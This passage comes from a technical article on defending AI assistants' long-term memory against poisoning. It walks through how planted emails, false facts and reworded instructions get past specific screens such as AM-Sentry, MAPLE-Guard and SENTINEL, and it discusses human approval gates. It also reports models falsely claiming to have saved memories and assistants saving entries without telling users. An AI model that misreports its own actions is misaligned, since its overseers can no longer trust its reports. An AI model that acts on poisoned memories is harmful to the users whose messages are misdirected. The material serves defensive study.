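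The probe scores also come from a small sample in which the hostile and harmless documents were identical apart from the planted passage. In real use, a probe would have to separate a hostile email from thousands of different harmless ones, including some that also contain instructions.

A developer who reaches a model through a company's online service usually cannot see its activations, so only the company could run the probe. The researchers also trained probes on one model and used them on another after mathematically aligning the two models' activations. These probes scored 0.74 to 0.85, but the alignment requires activations from both models, so it doesn't help with a closed one.

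### False statements with nothing to detect

Most of these checks look for signs of instructions to the assistant, so they may miss a plain false statement, such as a wrong address.

Karunanidhi tested this with simple false statements. He took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests assistants on long chat histories. For each question, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. One user, for example, had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The text contained no instructions, and nobody refined it to get past a filter.

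Aegis let all 360 exchanges into memory, although the same checks had caught 83.2 per cent of indirect injections. The false entries made up about 1.2 per cent of the memory, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not have changed this result, because the text of a false statement does not show that it is false. A detector would have to know the correct number of playlists to catch the wrong one. The result comes from a single product tested by its maker, so applying it to other detectors relies on the argument rather than on measurement. The argument is convincing for a statement like the playlist count.

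It is less convincing for weak-signal attacks in general. Without retraining, PromptArmor flagged 42.50 per cent of those in MPBench, probably because many of them contain something suspicious, such as advice to re-enter a password at an unfamiliar web address, even though they don't give an order. An attacker has to include something of this kind to get the user's password, but not to change a number or a brand preference.

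In the probe experiment, probes on a model's activations detected attacks with an AUROC above 0.9, but they may have learned only to recognise an instruction to save something. Every hostile document contained such an instruction, and the harmless documents did not. The results therefore don't show whether probes would detect a false statement that looks normal on the page.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B support this reading. The model did not store the planted memory in any of 250 attempts, yet probes on its activations were among the most accurate. Since no attack succeeded, the probes must have been detecting the presence of the planted text.

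A fairer test of the argument would train a probe on pairs of documents that differ only in whether a statement is true, such as an email with the colleague's real address and the same email with the false one. A model might show some internal sign of falsehood when a statement such as "the earth is flat" contradicts what it learned in training, but it learned nothing there about the colleague's address.

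A screen could flag every message that changes someone's contact details, but it would flag real changes along with false ones. To tell them apart, it would need information from outside the message, such as the company's directory or a reply from that person at the old address.

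## Screening the proposed memory itself

Once the system has proposed a memory, a screen can check a single short statement, such as a colleague's new address, instead of a whole message. Software can also look up where the statement came from and what memory already contains about that colleague. The screen can then check whether this source should be allowed to set this kind of fact. An email from a stranger may be good enough evidence of when a conference starts, but not of where to send a colleague's mail.

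*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests several defences, including filters on retrieved documents and stricter rules in the system prompt. Some stopped the assistant from later acting on a planted rule, but none prevented the memory write, because none intercepted the call that saves a fact. The planted rule was still in memory after two harmless sessions.

The clearest evidence for a second check comes from Torres and colleagues, who tested both kinds of screen on their GhostWriter attack messages. DataFilter flagged none of them. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85 per cent of the messages that contained orders but only 6 per cent of those that contained false facts or polite requests. The strictest version of AM-Sentry, which screens proposed memories, kept out about 85 per cent of the false facts and polite requests on three of the four models.

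The comparison makes AM-Sentry look slightly better than it is, because a check for whether an entry could do harm may also reject many true entries. How many it rejects depends on the rules.

### AM-Sentry's first two policies

AM-Sentry has three admission policies of increasing strictness. In each, a language model acts as a judge of every proposed memory.

Under the first policy, S1, the judge considers only whether the information will be useful later. This is a poor test for attacks, since a false memory, such as a colleague's new address, would be very useful if true. Under S1, GPT-5.4-mini let in about 97 per cent of the attacks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 80 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly all. An existing filter, A-MAC, which also scores usefulness, let in 84 per cent on average.

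The second policy, S2, has the judge give four scores between 0 and 1: the future usefulness of the entry (u), the reliability of the information (r), the type of entry (t) and its origin (o). Ordinary code then combines them:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

U measures usefulness and V measures vulnerability. The system stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

Torres and colleagues give the judge guidance on what to score. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. They do not publish scores for the changed-address email, but their guidance suggests u = 1, because the address is essential for writing to the colleague, and r = 0, because nothing supports the claim. The result is:

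U = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

V = 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08

Both values pass, so S2 would store the false address. Every contact detail passes the second test, because V for contact information is at most 0.1 even when the origin is completely unknown.

The next table applies the same formula to every type and origin in the guidance. Only the values in bold lead to rejection.

| Type of entry | User | Internal email | Client email | Untrusted email | Unknown origin |
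|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** | **1.00** |
| Workflow | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | **0.70** |
| Preference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact information | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V therefore mainly blocks instructions from strangers. It allows a workflow in an untrusted email, and a plain instruction from someone the judge classifies as a client. U doesn't make up for this, because any entry with the top usefulness score has a U of at least 0.6, however unreliable it is.

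The attacker can also choose the type of entry. Torres and colleagues wrote two emails about the same outside address. The first tells the assistant to copy the address on all client correspondence. The second introduces it as the address of a new colleague who handles records and would like to be included. If the sender counts as untrusted, the instruction scores 0.80 and S2 rejects it. The introduction can count as contact information, which scores 0.08.

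The measured results fit this calculation. Under S2, the write rate for polite or factual attacks was still at least 71 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini and between 70 and 84 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, S2 hardly improved on S1 and sometimes did worse. The attacks that S2 did stop probably failed on U, because the judge considered them unreliable or not very useful.

### The harm check in S3

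The third policy, S3, uses a checklist of seven items, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The last column below gives plausible scores for the false address, based on the published guidance.

| Item | Scores 1 | Scores 0 | False address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No potential for harm | Could change the assistant's behaviour | 0 |
| Sensitivity | No sensitive data | Overrides sensitive data | 1 |
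| Source | The user | Untrusted outside sender | 0 |
| Contradiction | No conflict with memory | Conflicts with several memories | 0.5 |
| Instruction | Gives information | Gives orders | 1 |
| Verifiability | Can be verified | Cannot be verified | 0 |
| Justification | Clear future use | Seems useless | 1 |

If the harm score is below 0.6, the system rejects the entry immediately. Torres and colleagues write that this score tests whether the content could redirect communications, enable unauthorised actions or leak information. A new address for a colleague redirects communications by definition, so S3 should reject the false address.

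Without the harm check, the email could get through. S3 averages sensitivity and source into C, and the last four items into N, then computes a final score:

C = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

N = (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.625

F = 0.6C + 0.4N = 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55

The threshold is 0.4, so an F of 0.55 would pass. If the judge treated an address as sensitive data and gave it 0 for sensitivity, F would drop to 0.25 and the entry would fail. With the harm check, the result does not depend on that judgement.

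But a real change of address redirects communications too. The guidance for the harm score does not mention the source, so an email from the colleague's own work account could fail just as a stranger's could. Read literally, the rule would reject even an address the user typed in. A language model may apply the guidance more leniently when the source is obviously trustworthy.

S3 reduced the average write rate to 15 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate was still 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models. A detailed checklist is of little use if the judge model can't follow it, and Llama had also blocked harmful and harmless entries indiscriminately under S1.

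On average, the assistants lost little usefulness. Torres and colleagues compared their answers with reference answers about the simulated work week, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. With A-MEM as the memory system, stricter policies lowered the score by at most 0.04, and the assistant called the right tool about as often as before. Stricter policies reduced usefulness more with ExpeL.

This seems to conflict with the worry about genuine changes. One explanation is that the test contains few changes that could do harm. It includes events such as a moved meeting room and a rescheduled demonstration, and the published scores average these with questions about facts that never changed. An assistant could fail to save any new email address and still score well. The judge may also have let genuine changes through. Measuring how often S3 rejects genuine changes of contact details would settle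 the question.

Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. An attacker who had read the S2 rules could avoid rejection by rewording an instruction as a statement. S3 would be harder to get around because its harm check is based on what an entry would do, though an attacker could try to make the effect less obvious.

### A judge for the judge

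The judge in S3 reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text could contain instructions to the judge. If an entry passes the checklist, AM-Sentry therefore sends the seven scores and the metadata about the source to a second judge. The second judge looks for signs that planted text misled the first, such as a perfect source trust score for an unknown sender.

The published procedure doesn't list the memory's text among the second judge's inputs. This is sensible, because a model can't follow hostile instructions it never receives, but it also limits what the second judge can find. If the first judge mistakenly rates a false address as harmless without having been manipulated, the scores may still look consistent.

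Torres and colleagues report results only for S3 as a whole, so the second judge's contribution is unknown. Testing the second judge would require attacks aimed at the first judge, but most of the attacks used for these results were aimed at the assistant's later behaviour.

### Provenance as a signal

*The Price of Safety* (2026) divides defences applied when a memory is written into those that scan content, check provenance (a record of where a memory came from and how it was produced) or look for anomalies. Scanning a proposed memory has much the same weakness as scanning the email it came from. *MemMorph* (2026) tests a language model that audits each memory record for anything suspicious. The auditor cut the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half the tasks because the planted records read like normal ones.

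*SMSR* (2026) compares scanning a memory entry's content with checking its provenance. Its software requires each new entry to carry a cryptographic signature, a code that only a holder of the right key can produce. In one attack, the researchers wrote the planted entries as fluent company policy, without any blacklisted words. A text filter stopped none of them, and the signature check stopped all of them.

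The signature check failed when the hostile entry had a valid signature, which is a serious weakness against indirect attacks. In the changed-address case, the assistant writes the entry itself, so if it signs everything it writes, the false address will have a valid signature. The signature proves that the assistant wrote the entry, but it doesn't show where the assistant got the information, which matters more.

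Software has to keep a record of the original source when the assistant rewrites a message. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a claim in memory should get no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. For example, if the assistant combines the user's note about a contract with a stranger's email about where to send it, the address in the summary keeps the email's low authority, even though the user supplied the rest.

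The software must also record each memory's source itself, because an email can claim to come from the personnel department and the assistant may repeat that claim in the memory. In the same proposal, the model that writes the memory cannot change the trust record, and the check ignores any claims about provenance in the text. SENTINEL, a filter described in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), shows why this is necessary. Its provenance layer accepted a hostile entry that named the assistant as its source, and only a later layer rejected it.

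### Four outcomes in MAPLE-Guard

AM-Sentry either stores an entry or drops it. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the screen allow an entry, reject it, rewrite it, or quarantine it, which means keeping it in storage where no assistant can retrieve it. Quarantine makes a false alarm less harmful, since someone can still release the entry.

MAPLE-Guard is for systems in which several assistants work together and can share memories. It calculates each entry's risk with fixed rules, without a language model. Provenance has the largest weight, at 0.24. Lineage, which counts signs that the entry passed between assistants or came from a tool, is next at 0.20. Most of the remaining weight goes to wording, such as claims of past success, instructions, or phrases that tie a question to a particular answer.

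The write gate applies its rules in order:

- **Reject** anything that matches patterns for passwords or other secrets.
- **Quarantine** an entry if its total risk is at least 0.50 and its provenance or lineage is also suspicious. Two further rules cover suspicious sources combined with suspicious claims, and high hazard combined with low trust.
- **Rewrite** an entry that looks like an instruction, or that has a risk of at least 0.38 and contains certain suspicious phrases.
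- **Allow** everything else.

Rewriting lowers the entry's trust level and adds a notice that the evidence is unverified. It leaves the original words in place, so it works only if the assistant later takes the notice into account.

The published weights give a total risk of about 0.25 for the false address. This assumes that the software marks the email as external (provenance 0.85, lineage 0.18), that the wording raises no alarm and that the assistant has the default trust score:

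0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

MAPLE-Guard gives provenance the most weight, but even the worst possible scores for provenance, lineage and the writing assistant add up to only 0.46. An entry without suspicious wording therefore can't reach the 0.50 needed for quarantine on total risk, and the gate would allow it unless the separate rule on hazard and trust applied.

The rules are stricter when an assistant tries to move an entry into shared memory. Any entry that came from an external source is then quarantined. The false address could mislead one user's assistant, but it would not spread to the rest of the team by this route.

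Xiong and colleagues tested MAPLE-Guard with five combinations of task and attack. In the main experiments, three of eight assistants were hostile, which makes for a stronger attacker than an outsider who can only send an email. One comparison used Gemma as the model on tasks that involved choosing actions in apps. When the system checked memories only at retrieval, honest assistants both retrieved planted memories and failed in 21.6 per cent of their final answers. With the full system, the share was 0.1 per cent.

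The write gate accounts for only part of the result. In a separate test on long chat histories, removing the gate for shared memory raised the same measure from 0.9 to 14.5 per cent, while removing the write gate raised it by less.

After each task, MAPLE-Guard also used the benchmark's correct answers, which a real assistant would lack, to adjust the trust it assigned to the memories involved. Without this feedback, the share of harmful outcomes in the app test rose from 0.1 to 16.3 per cent. The designers also assume that nobody forges the metadata.

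Without an attack, the system changed the task success rate by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points. It therefore did little harm to ordinary tasks, although the tests used benchmark questions rather than tasks such as changing someone's contacts.

### Source reputation and novelty

In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) score each new item on the reputation of its source, its reliability label and its novelty. Novelty is one minus the item's similarity to the closest entry already in memory. The software stores the item if the weighted sum of the three scores reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it archives the item so the system can restore it later.

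The researchers mixed 73 correct facts about 20 well-known subjects from Wikipedia with 292 false ones. The gate admitted all the correct facts and only 29 to 37 of the false ones, which raised the share of questions answered correctly from 85.2 to 98.1 per cent. The benefit was larger on invented drug data, which, like a colleague's address, no model could have learned in training. With eight false facts for every true one, the gate raised accuracy on this data from 32.0 to 96.6 per cent.

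These results depend heavily on the source signals. In a smaller test on artificial facts, the source label alone gave 100 per cent accuracy, while novelty alone gave 58 per cent. The researchers had given correct facts good labels and false facts bad ones, so the perfect score is unsurprising.

Accuracy fell from 98 to 78 per cent when 5 per cent of the trusted sources were given false facts, and to 52 per cent when 20 per cent were. The samples were small and the results varied widely between runs, but accuracy clearly fell as more of the trusted sources were wrong. An attacker who takes over a supplier's real email account would benefit from this weakness.

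Researchers also disagree about how to treat novelty. Zahn and Chana treat it as a reason to store an item, because a repeated fact adds little. One of the defences tested by Gao and colleagues rejects entries that look unusual compared with trusted memories. Both approaches are reasonable for their own purpose, but neither helps much with the changed address, because the real and false versions are about equally similar to what is already in memory.

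### Contradictions and high-stakes subjects

A screen can detect that a changed address conflicts with the old one. Gao and colleagues also tested a defence that compares each proposed memory with trusted entries and looks for attempts to replace, redirect or contradict them. The defence needs entries to compare against, so the software first stores a trusted set without checking them.

A real assistant may not start with the correct information in memory. If the first address it learns for a colleague is false, that address contradicts nothing, and the true one will look suspicious when it arrives. A check for contradictions therefore protects whatever entered memory first, unless the software also considers which entry has the better source.

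AM-Sentry gives contradiction little influence. It is one of four minor items in S3 and contributes at most 0.1 to the final score. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes giving it the most weight. Faizan is a researcher at Forcepoint, and his scheme adds risk points to a proposed memory:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
| A phrase such as "remember this" or "from now on" | 30 |
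| A contact, vendor or web domain new to the organisation | 30 |
| A sensitive subject, such as payments, banking or vendor details | 20 |

The scheme also takes the source's reputation into account, but doesn't assign it a fixed number of points. When a new memory conflicts with an old one, the system keeps the old one and holds back the new one until the user confirms it.

The false address would score 70 points if its domain were new, with 40 for the conflict and 30 for the domain. This is the same score as Faizan's example of a "High Risk" memory. A real move to a new company would score just as high, so the points do not separate true changes from false ones. But the consequences are milder than in AM-Sentry, because the user can still accept the real change.

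The rule on sensitive subjects seems particularly useful for payments. A mistake can be expensive, and people rarely change their bank details, so checking every change would take little effort. The same rule would soon become a nuisance if it applied to meeting times.

Faizan presents no measurements, so the point values are a starting suggestion with no evidence yet that they work. His article includes a short demonstration program, but it uses different rules, has no check for contradictions and scores the memory when the user asks a question, after it has been stored.

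### Does the memory match its source?

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that language models sometimes make things up when they extract facts from a conversation. For example, a model may store that Alice graduated in 2015 when the year in the text is 2012. ConsistencyGate has a language model rate how strongly the source supports the proposed memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeats the rating five times and stores the memory if the average is at least 0.7.

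Comparing a proposed memory with its source can catch an address that the assistant invented, but not one that it copied from a false email, because the memory matches the email. A careful check might notice if the assistant had recorded someone's claim as a fact, but the attacker can avoid this by stating the claim as fact in the email.

ConsistencyGate worked almost perfectly on a set of short artificial texts, where half of the proposed facts were wrong but only 1.2 per cent of the facts it stored were. It did much worse on real conversations. For one benchmark, the researchers took 50 true facts from long chats and changed one detail in each to make 50 false ones. Going by the published rates, the gate stored 29 of the true facts and 15 of the false ones, so it kept out 70 per cent of the false facts but also 42 per cent of the true ones. On a second benchmark, with 41 pairs from shorter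 chats, it stored 38 true facts and 22 false ones.

In these two tests, the gate looked for supporting text in the assistant's memory, where the researchers had already placed the correct facts. The tests therefore resemble a check for contradictions, and they suggest that a language model misses many conflicts even when the correct facts are in memory. The researchers think the gate rejected true facts in the long chats because people often implied them or spread them over several messages.

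A false address for the colleague passes if it is compared with the email alone. It may fail if it is compared with memory, but a real change of address may fail too. Zhang and Li recommend their gate mainly for facts extracted from documents and tools, which is also where an attacker is most likely to plant false facts.

### Attackers and ordinary errors

These designs differ in what their researchers tested them against.

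| Design | What the tests used | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Sentry | Hostile emails and calendar invitations | No |
| MAPLE-Guard | Hostile assistants and planted entries | No |
| *SMSR* | Planted entries, some written to get past text filters | Partly |
| SENTINEL, in a later test | Notes written by a language model | Yes |
| Source and novelty gating | False facts, some from trusted sources | No attacker |
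| ConsistencyGate | Facts with one wrong detail | No attacker |
| Faizan's risk points | No measurements | No attacker |

Good results against ordinary errors are weak evidence that a screen will stop attackers, because attackers can deliberately choose a subject the screen doesn't check or use a trusted account.

An attacker who knows what SENTINEL looks for can evade it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports a test in which a language model was given a list of everything SENTINEL looks for and wrote memory notes that avoided every phrase and number on it. The notes claimed that the assistant had already completed a safety step. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they worked in at least 98 per cent of attempts, whether SENTINEL was on or off. They were ordinary sentences, such as a statement that a source had already been processed, so a filter that rejected such sentences would also reject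 the assistant's genuine notes.

That paper's alternative checks whether the step actually happened and ignores the wording. None of the same attacks succeeded against it in 300 attempts on each model. The check works because software can keep a record of what the assistant did. It can't verify a claim about where a colleague now works, because the software has no record of that.

### What the screen should hand on

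If a screen cannot determine whether a change is genuine, it can pass the proposed memory to a person. A score of 70 would give that person little basis for a decision, so they need the source, the reason for the flag, any conflict with existing entries, and what remains uncertain.

For the changed address, the screen could supply the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | New email address for a colleague |
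| Source | An email from an outside account that has never written to the user before |
| Reason for the flag | The change would redirect future messages |
| Conflict | The current address, which the user entered in March |
| Uncertainty | No check against the company directory |

The software should take a proposed memory's source from its own records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory units that are labelled with their source, version, sensitivity and time when they are written, which also makes a bad write easier to undo. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes signing each entry with the key of whoever wrote it. If the assistant made an entry from several messages, the record should include all of them, because a false detail may come from only one.

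Faizan's example record includes the source, the date and whether the user has confirmed the memory. It has no field for the signals that produced the risk score or for the entry that the new memory contradicts. If a reviewer sees a new address without the old one, for example, they may not realise that they are approving a replacement.

Averaging several scores can easily hide uncertainty. Suppose ConsistencyGate's judge gives one memory five scores of 0.7 and another scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Both average 0.7 and pass, even though the judge's scores for the second vary widely. A screen should report that variation. It should also distinguish between finding no conflict and having no earlier entry to compare with.

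Zhang and Li warn that people may treat a memory as factually verified because it passed a consistency check. The false address could accurately be labeled "matches the email", but not "verified".

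## How a human approval gate works and what it adds

An approval gate holds a proposed memory back until a person accepts it, and the entry stays out of use if nobody responds. This gives the user time to phone the colleague and ask whether she has really moved, which a screen that flags the changed address cannot determine.

### What a person can add

Users know some things about themselves that an automated screen cannot look up. If a marketing page plants a preference for a brand of drinks, the user knows at once whether she has that preference, and she can just as easily recognize an invented illness or money problem. Vaguer claims are harder to judge. A user who has never thought about whether she prefers short answers may approve an entry that says she does, because it sounds reasonable.

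The user doesn't know whether the colleague's address has changed, but she can check another way, such as by calling a phone number she already had. A number in the email can't confirm the change, since the sender may have made that up too. Software could check the addresses of colleagues in a company directory without involving anyone, so the user's effort is most valuable for clients, suppliers and friends who are not in any directory.

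The user has no good way to check some claims, such as the advice in Dash and colleagues' network document to re-enter a password at a certain web address. Most employees wouldn't know whether that advice is genuine, so their approval would be a guess. Someone in the IT department could tell in seconds, so a company's gate should send entries like this one there. A private user with nobody to ask is better off rejecting the entry or leaving it pending.

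A person's decision also does not depend on the model that read the planted text. Instructions aimed at a judge model such as AM-Sentry's do not work on a person, and seeing them would probably alert her to the attack. But a user who has read the false email and believed it will approve the new address for the same reason the assistant proposed it. And if the assistant writes the approval request, the user is judging the model's account of the email and can repeat its mistake.

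The strongest practical argument for the gate is that one rejection can prevent many later effects. If the user writes to the colleague ten times, the gate requires one decision instead of the ten needed to confirm the address before every message. Rejection should also prevent the later copies that Yang and colleagues observed.

Rejecting the entry does not remove the email from the current conversation, where the assistant may use the false address before anyone has reviewed the entry. If the assistant reads the email again next week, it may propose the same entry again, so the software should keep a record of what the user rejected. The user also has to review many entries that no later request will retrieve. A mistaken approval can do lasting damage, because the false address is then stored as something the user approved.

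### From proposal to stored entry

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) sets out a complete design for an approval gate. memorywire is a common format for memory operations, with software that connects it to five storage systems, including Mem0 and Letta. An assistant can write an entry, search memory, delete entries, merge duplicates, or expire old entries under a general rule. The gate can cover writing, deleting and merging.

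For the changed address, the process would go as follows:

1. The assistant asks to store the new address and sets a flag that requires approval.
2. The software stages the entry. It saves the address in the database but puts the value −1 in the field for the time of deletion, which marks the entry as pending.
3. The software compares the proposal with current memory and shows the reviewer the difference.
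4. While the entry is pending, searches leave it out, because they return only entries whose deletion field is empty.
5. The reviewer approves or rejects the entry. Approval empties the deletion field, so searches can now find the address. Rejection deletes the entry.
6. The software logs the decision and the reviewer's identity.

Approving a new address does not remove the old one. The reviewer can also merge the new entry with an existing one or delete an entry that it replaces. If she does neither, a later search may return both addresses, and the assistant has to choose between them.

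Memory can also change while a proposal is waiting. Suppose the assistant proposes on Monday to replace the colleague's address, and the user corrects the old entry by hand on Tuesday. If she approves Monday's proposal on Wednesday, the software could overwrite her correction. Nous Research prevents this in HERMES by recording the full entry that a proposed edit or removal would affect. If that entry has changed by the time the user approves, HERMES refuses the write. memorywire checks that a proposed entry belongs to the right assistant and is still pending, but Munirathinam does not describe a check that the old entry is unchanged.

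The log helps an investigator trace a planted memory to the request that created it. The code in memorywire adds records to the log and never edits them, but the log has no other protection, so anyone who can write to the database file can change or delete the records.

Munirathinam, an independent researcher, is the sole author of this preprint. His experiments measure search accuracy, speed, compatibility between storage systems, resistance to a compromised storage system, and recovery after poisoning. The compatibility tests include a case with a pending entry, and no storage system failed any test it ran. This is some evidence that the software holds entries back as designed. None of the experiments had a person review a memory, so they don't show whether people make good decisions.

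He plans to study 10 to 20 people who run AI assistants, mainly to find out whether reviewers work faster with the gate than by approving everything blindly. That comparison is odd because blind approval takes almost no time. It would be more useful to measure how many false entries the reviewers reject and how many true ones they approve.

### Making the gate binding

memorywire's approval flag is off by default, and whatever program requests the write decides whether to set it. If that program is an assistant that a hostile email has misled, it can simply leave the flag out, and the false address goes straight into memory. Munirathinam lists the default as a remaining risk. His format also allows policy rules that send matching writes to a reviewer even without the flag, and he plans to let operators require approval by source, type or content. A rule such as "hold every change to contact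 details" is much safer than the flag, because the assistant cannot avoid it by leaving something out.

The storage layer, the software that changes the memory store, has to enforce the rule. It should let the assistant only propose changes, and commit them only with a credential that the assistant does not have. memorywire's default setup does not go this far. Its review page requires no login unless the operator sets a password-like token. With its simplest storage system, pending and live entries share one database file, so an assistant that can run programs and write to that file could clear the pending mark itself.

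HERMES keeps its memory in two text files. An approval gate on its memory tool would be of little use if the assistant could edit those files with another tool. The operator could prevent this by running the assistant under an account that does not have permission to change the files.

The gate also has to cover every process that writes to memory. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to its documentation from August 2025, the assistant could save a memory through a tool call, while a second model monitored the conversation and extracted memories on its own. A gate on the tool call alone would have missed everything the second model saved. Compaction and skill creation need the same gate because they can store the false address without the assistant deciding to remember it.

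Even memorywire has a background process that could bypass its gate. By default, the process scores recent entries every 60 seconds and copies the most important ones to long-term memory as ordinary writes. Those writes skip review unless a policy rule covers them or the process sets the flag. The gate also doesn't cover expiry, so a misled assistant could remove old entries without approval, including the colleague's real address, leaving nothing in memory to contradict the false one.

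Researchers have paid little attention to this stage. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on assistants with persistent memory in *Always-On Agents* and found that 269 dealt with retrieval but only 87 with validation between a write and live memory. Most of those 87 relied on filtering at retrieval. Ding and colleagues also point out that when users edit memories by hand, no check catches an edit that makes the memory inconsistent. The same could happen when a reviewer rewrites a proposal before approving it, so the software should check the edited version as well.

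An assistant's own report of what it has saved cannot replace the gate, because an attacker can get the assistant to save something without telling the user, as *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* shows. Nous Research also warns that models, especially small ones, often claim to have saved something when they never called the memory tool.

### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval request needs to show the user what the software will store and what will change as a result. A request that just says "Update contact details?" would be only slightly better than the question about Einstein in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

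Suppose the colleague is called Dana. The next table shows a possible review screen for her new address and where the software should get each item.

| Item | On the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | "Dana's work email is dana@newfirm.example" | The proposed memory, word for word |
| Old value | "dana@company.example", which you entered in March | The memory store |
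| Source | This morning's email from an outside account that has never written to you before, with a link to open it | The software's record of what the assistant read |
| Proposed by | The background memory manager, without a request from you | The software's record of the write |
| Where it applies | All your future conversations | The memory settings |
| Expected effect | Messages to Dana will go to the new address, and so will contracts, because your contract routine looks up her address | A search for procedures that use the entry |
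| Not checked | The company directory | The screen's report |

The proposed text is the only one of these items that the assistant should write. Ordinary software can compare two entries or look up a sender. memorywire's review request can include a free-text explanation of why the write is needed. If the assistant writes that explanation, an attacker may have influenced it, so the screen should label it as the assistant's claim.

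The expected effect is the hardest item to get right, because software can find the procedures that use Dana's address but cannot list every way a model might use a vague preference. Ding and colleagues suggest recording whether an entry is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment the assistant may carry out. That would at least tell the reviewer whether she is approving background information or something the assistant will act on.

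This screen shows the user that a stranger wants to redirect her messages and that her March entry has a different address. She phones Dana on the number she already has. If Dana has not moved, the user rejects the entry. If Dana has moved, the user approves the new address and has the software remove the old one. If Dana doesn't answer, the entry stays pending and the assistant keeps using the old address. That could delay a few messages if the change is real, but this is usually a smaller problem than sending contracts to a stranger.

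People may approve a memory's text without noticing where the memory applies. In *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes approving memories that were each specific to one project, then finding that they seemed to apply to all his projects. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026), when its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, asks permission to store a memory, the prompt now states whether the entry is a preference visible only to the user or a fact visible to everyone who contributes to the project.

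Skills are often too long for a small screen, so when a HERMES user reviews one on a messaging platform, the assistant shows only a one-line gist. The user can approve the skill from the gist alone, and has to go elsewhere to see the full changes. A gist such as "updated the contract routine" would not reveal that the routine now copies in a stranger, so the software should at least show any new address, server or command in full.

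### What products do

Munirathinam writes that there is no ready-made human approval step for assistants, but several products have their own approval gates. Others notify the user after a memory is active, or provide a page where she can look for it.

| Product and date | Approval before storage | Notice afterwards | Page for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES, autumn 2026 | Optional, and off by default for new entries | A short line in the chat by default | A timeline for editing and deleting entries |
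| GitHub Copilot, May 2026 | A permission prompt | Not described | Settings for reviewing and deleting entries |
| Cursor, July 2025 | For memories that a background process generated | Not described | Settings |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Not described | Sources may appear below a response | A summary of memory |
| Anthropic's memory tool, November 2025 | Up to the developer | Up to the developer | Up to the developer |

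With approval on, HERMES immediately prompts the user to decide on entries that the assistant proposes in its interactive command line. On messaging platforms, in scripts and in the background review, it queues them for the user to decide on individually or all together. With approval off, the background review still needs permission to edit or remove an existing entry, but it can add new ones freely. HERMES would therefore hold back the false address if the background review tried to overwrite the old one, but not if it added the false address as a new entry.

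By default, HERMES notifies the user only that memory has changed. A more detailed setting adds a preview of the change, and another turns the notice off while the writes continue. Even the detailed notice comes after the write. This delay does less harm than it might because a new entry reaches the system prompt only in the next session, which gives an attentive user some time to delete it.

Cursor introduced its approvals in version 1.2 "to preserve trust", and users could edit a memory as well as approve it. It is unclear what happened to the feature later. In *Are my memories gone?* (2025), a forum thread from November, a reply states that Cursor intentionally removed memories from version 2.1. A reply in *Memory tool dissapeared*, from about January 2026, states that the feature was still there and only the interface for managing it had gone. In *Can't clear memories*, from around the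 end of 2025, another user complained that the assistant still reported 32 memories and that he could find no way to delete them. If the second reply is right, users may have been left with approved memories that they could no longer review.

Anthropic lets developers decide whether their applications hold each memory write until the user accepts it. In Rehberger's 2025 demonstration, Gemini only notified the user of the memory write. OpenClaw does not ask for approval of new skills by default.

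OpenAI describes ways to correct ChatGPT's memories after they are saved but doesn't describe an approval step. The memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT can use, so a user who checks it might not find the false address. She may notice the address later if the email appears among the sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response.

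OpenAI's background process would also make an approval gate harder to build, because the false address may never appear as a separate proposed memory. OpenAI could show users what changed between the old and new versions and ask them to accept the changes. But one update might include the false address in a long list of true changes.

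## What reviewers catch when a screen comes first

A user who has to approve every proposed memory will see far more true ones than false ones. To reduce the user's work, a developer can screen the memories before the approval step and use the result in one of three ways.

The software can reject whatever the screen flags. This saves the user the most effort, but nobody sees the true memories it rejects by mistake. If Dana really has moved and the screen blocks her new address, the assistant keeps writing to the old one and the user doesn't know why.

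The software can instead put the most suspicious proposals first, so that the user reads them while she is fresh. But the false entries that the screen missed then end up near the bottom, where she is most likely to skim or stop.

The screen can also attach a warning to each flagged proposal. If most warnings are false alarms, the user may start to click past them. She may also assume that an entry without a warning is safe.

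### The arithmetic of 1,000 proposals

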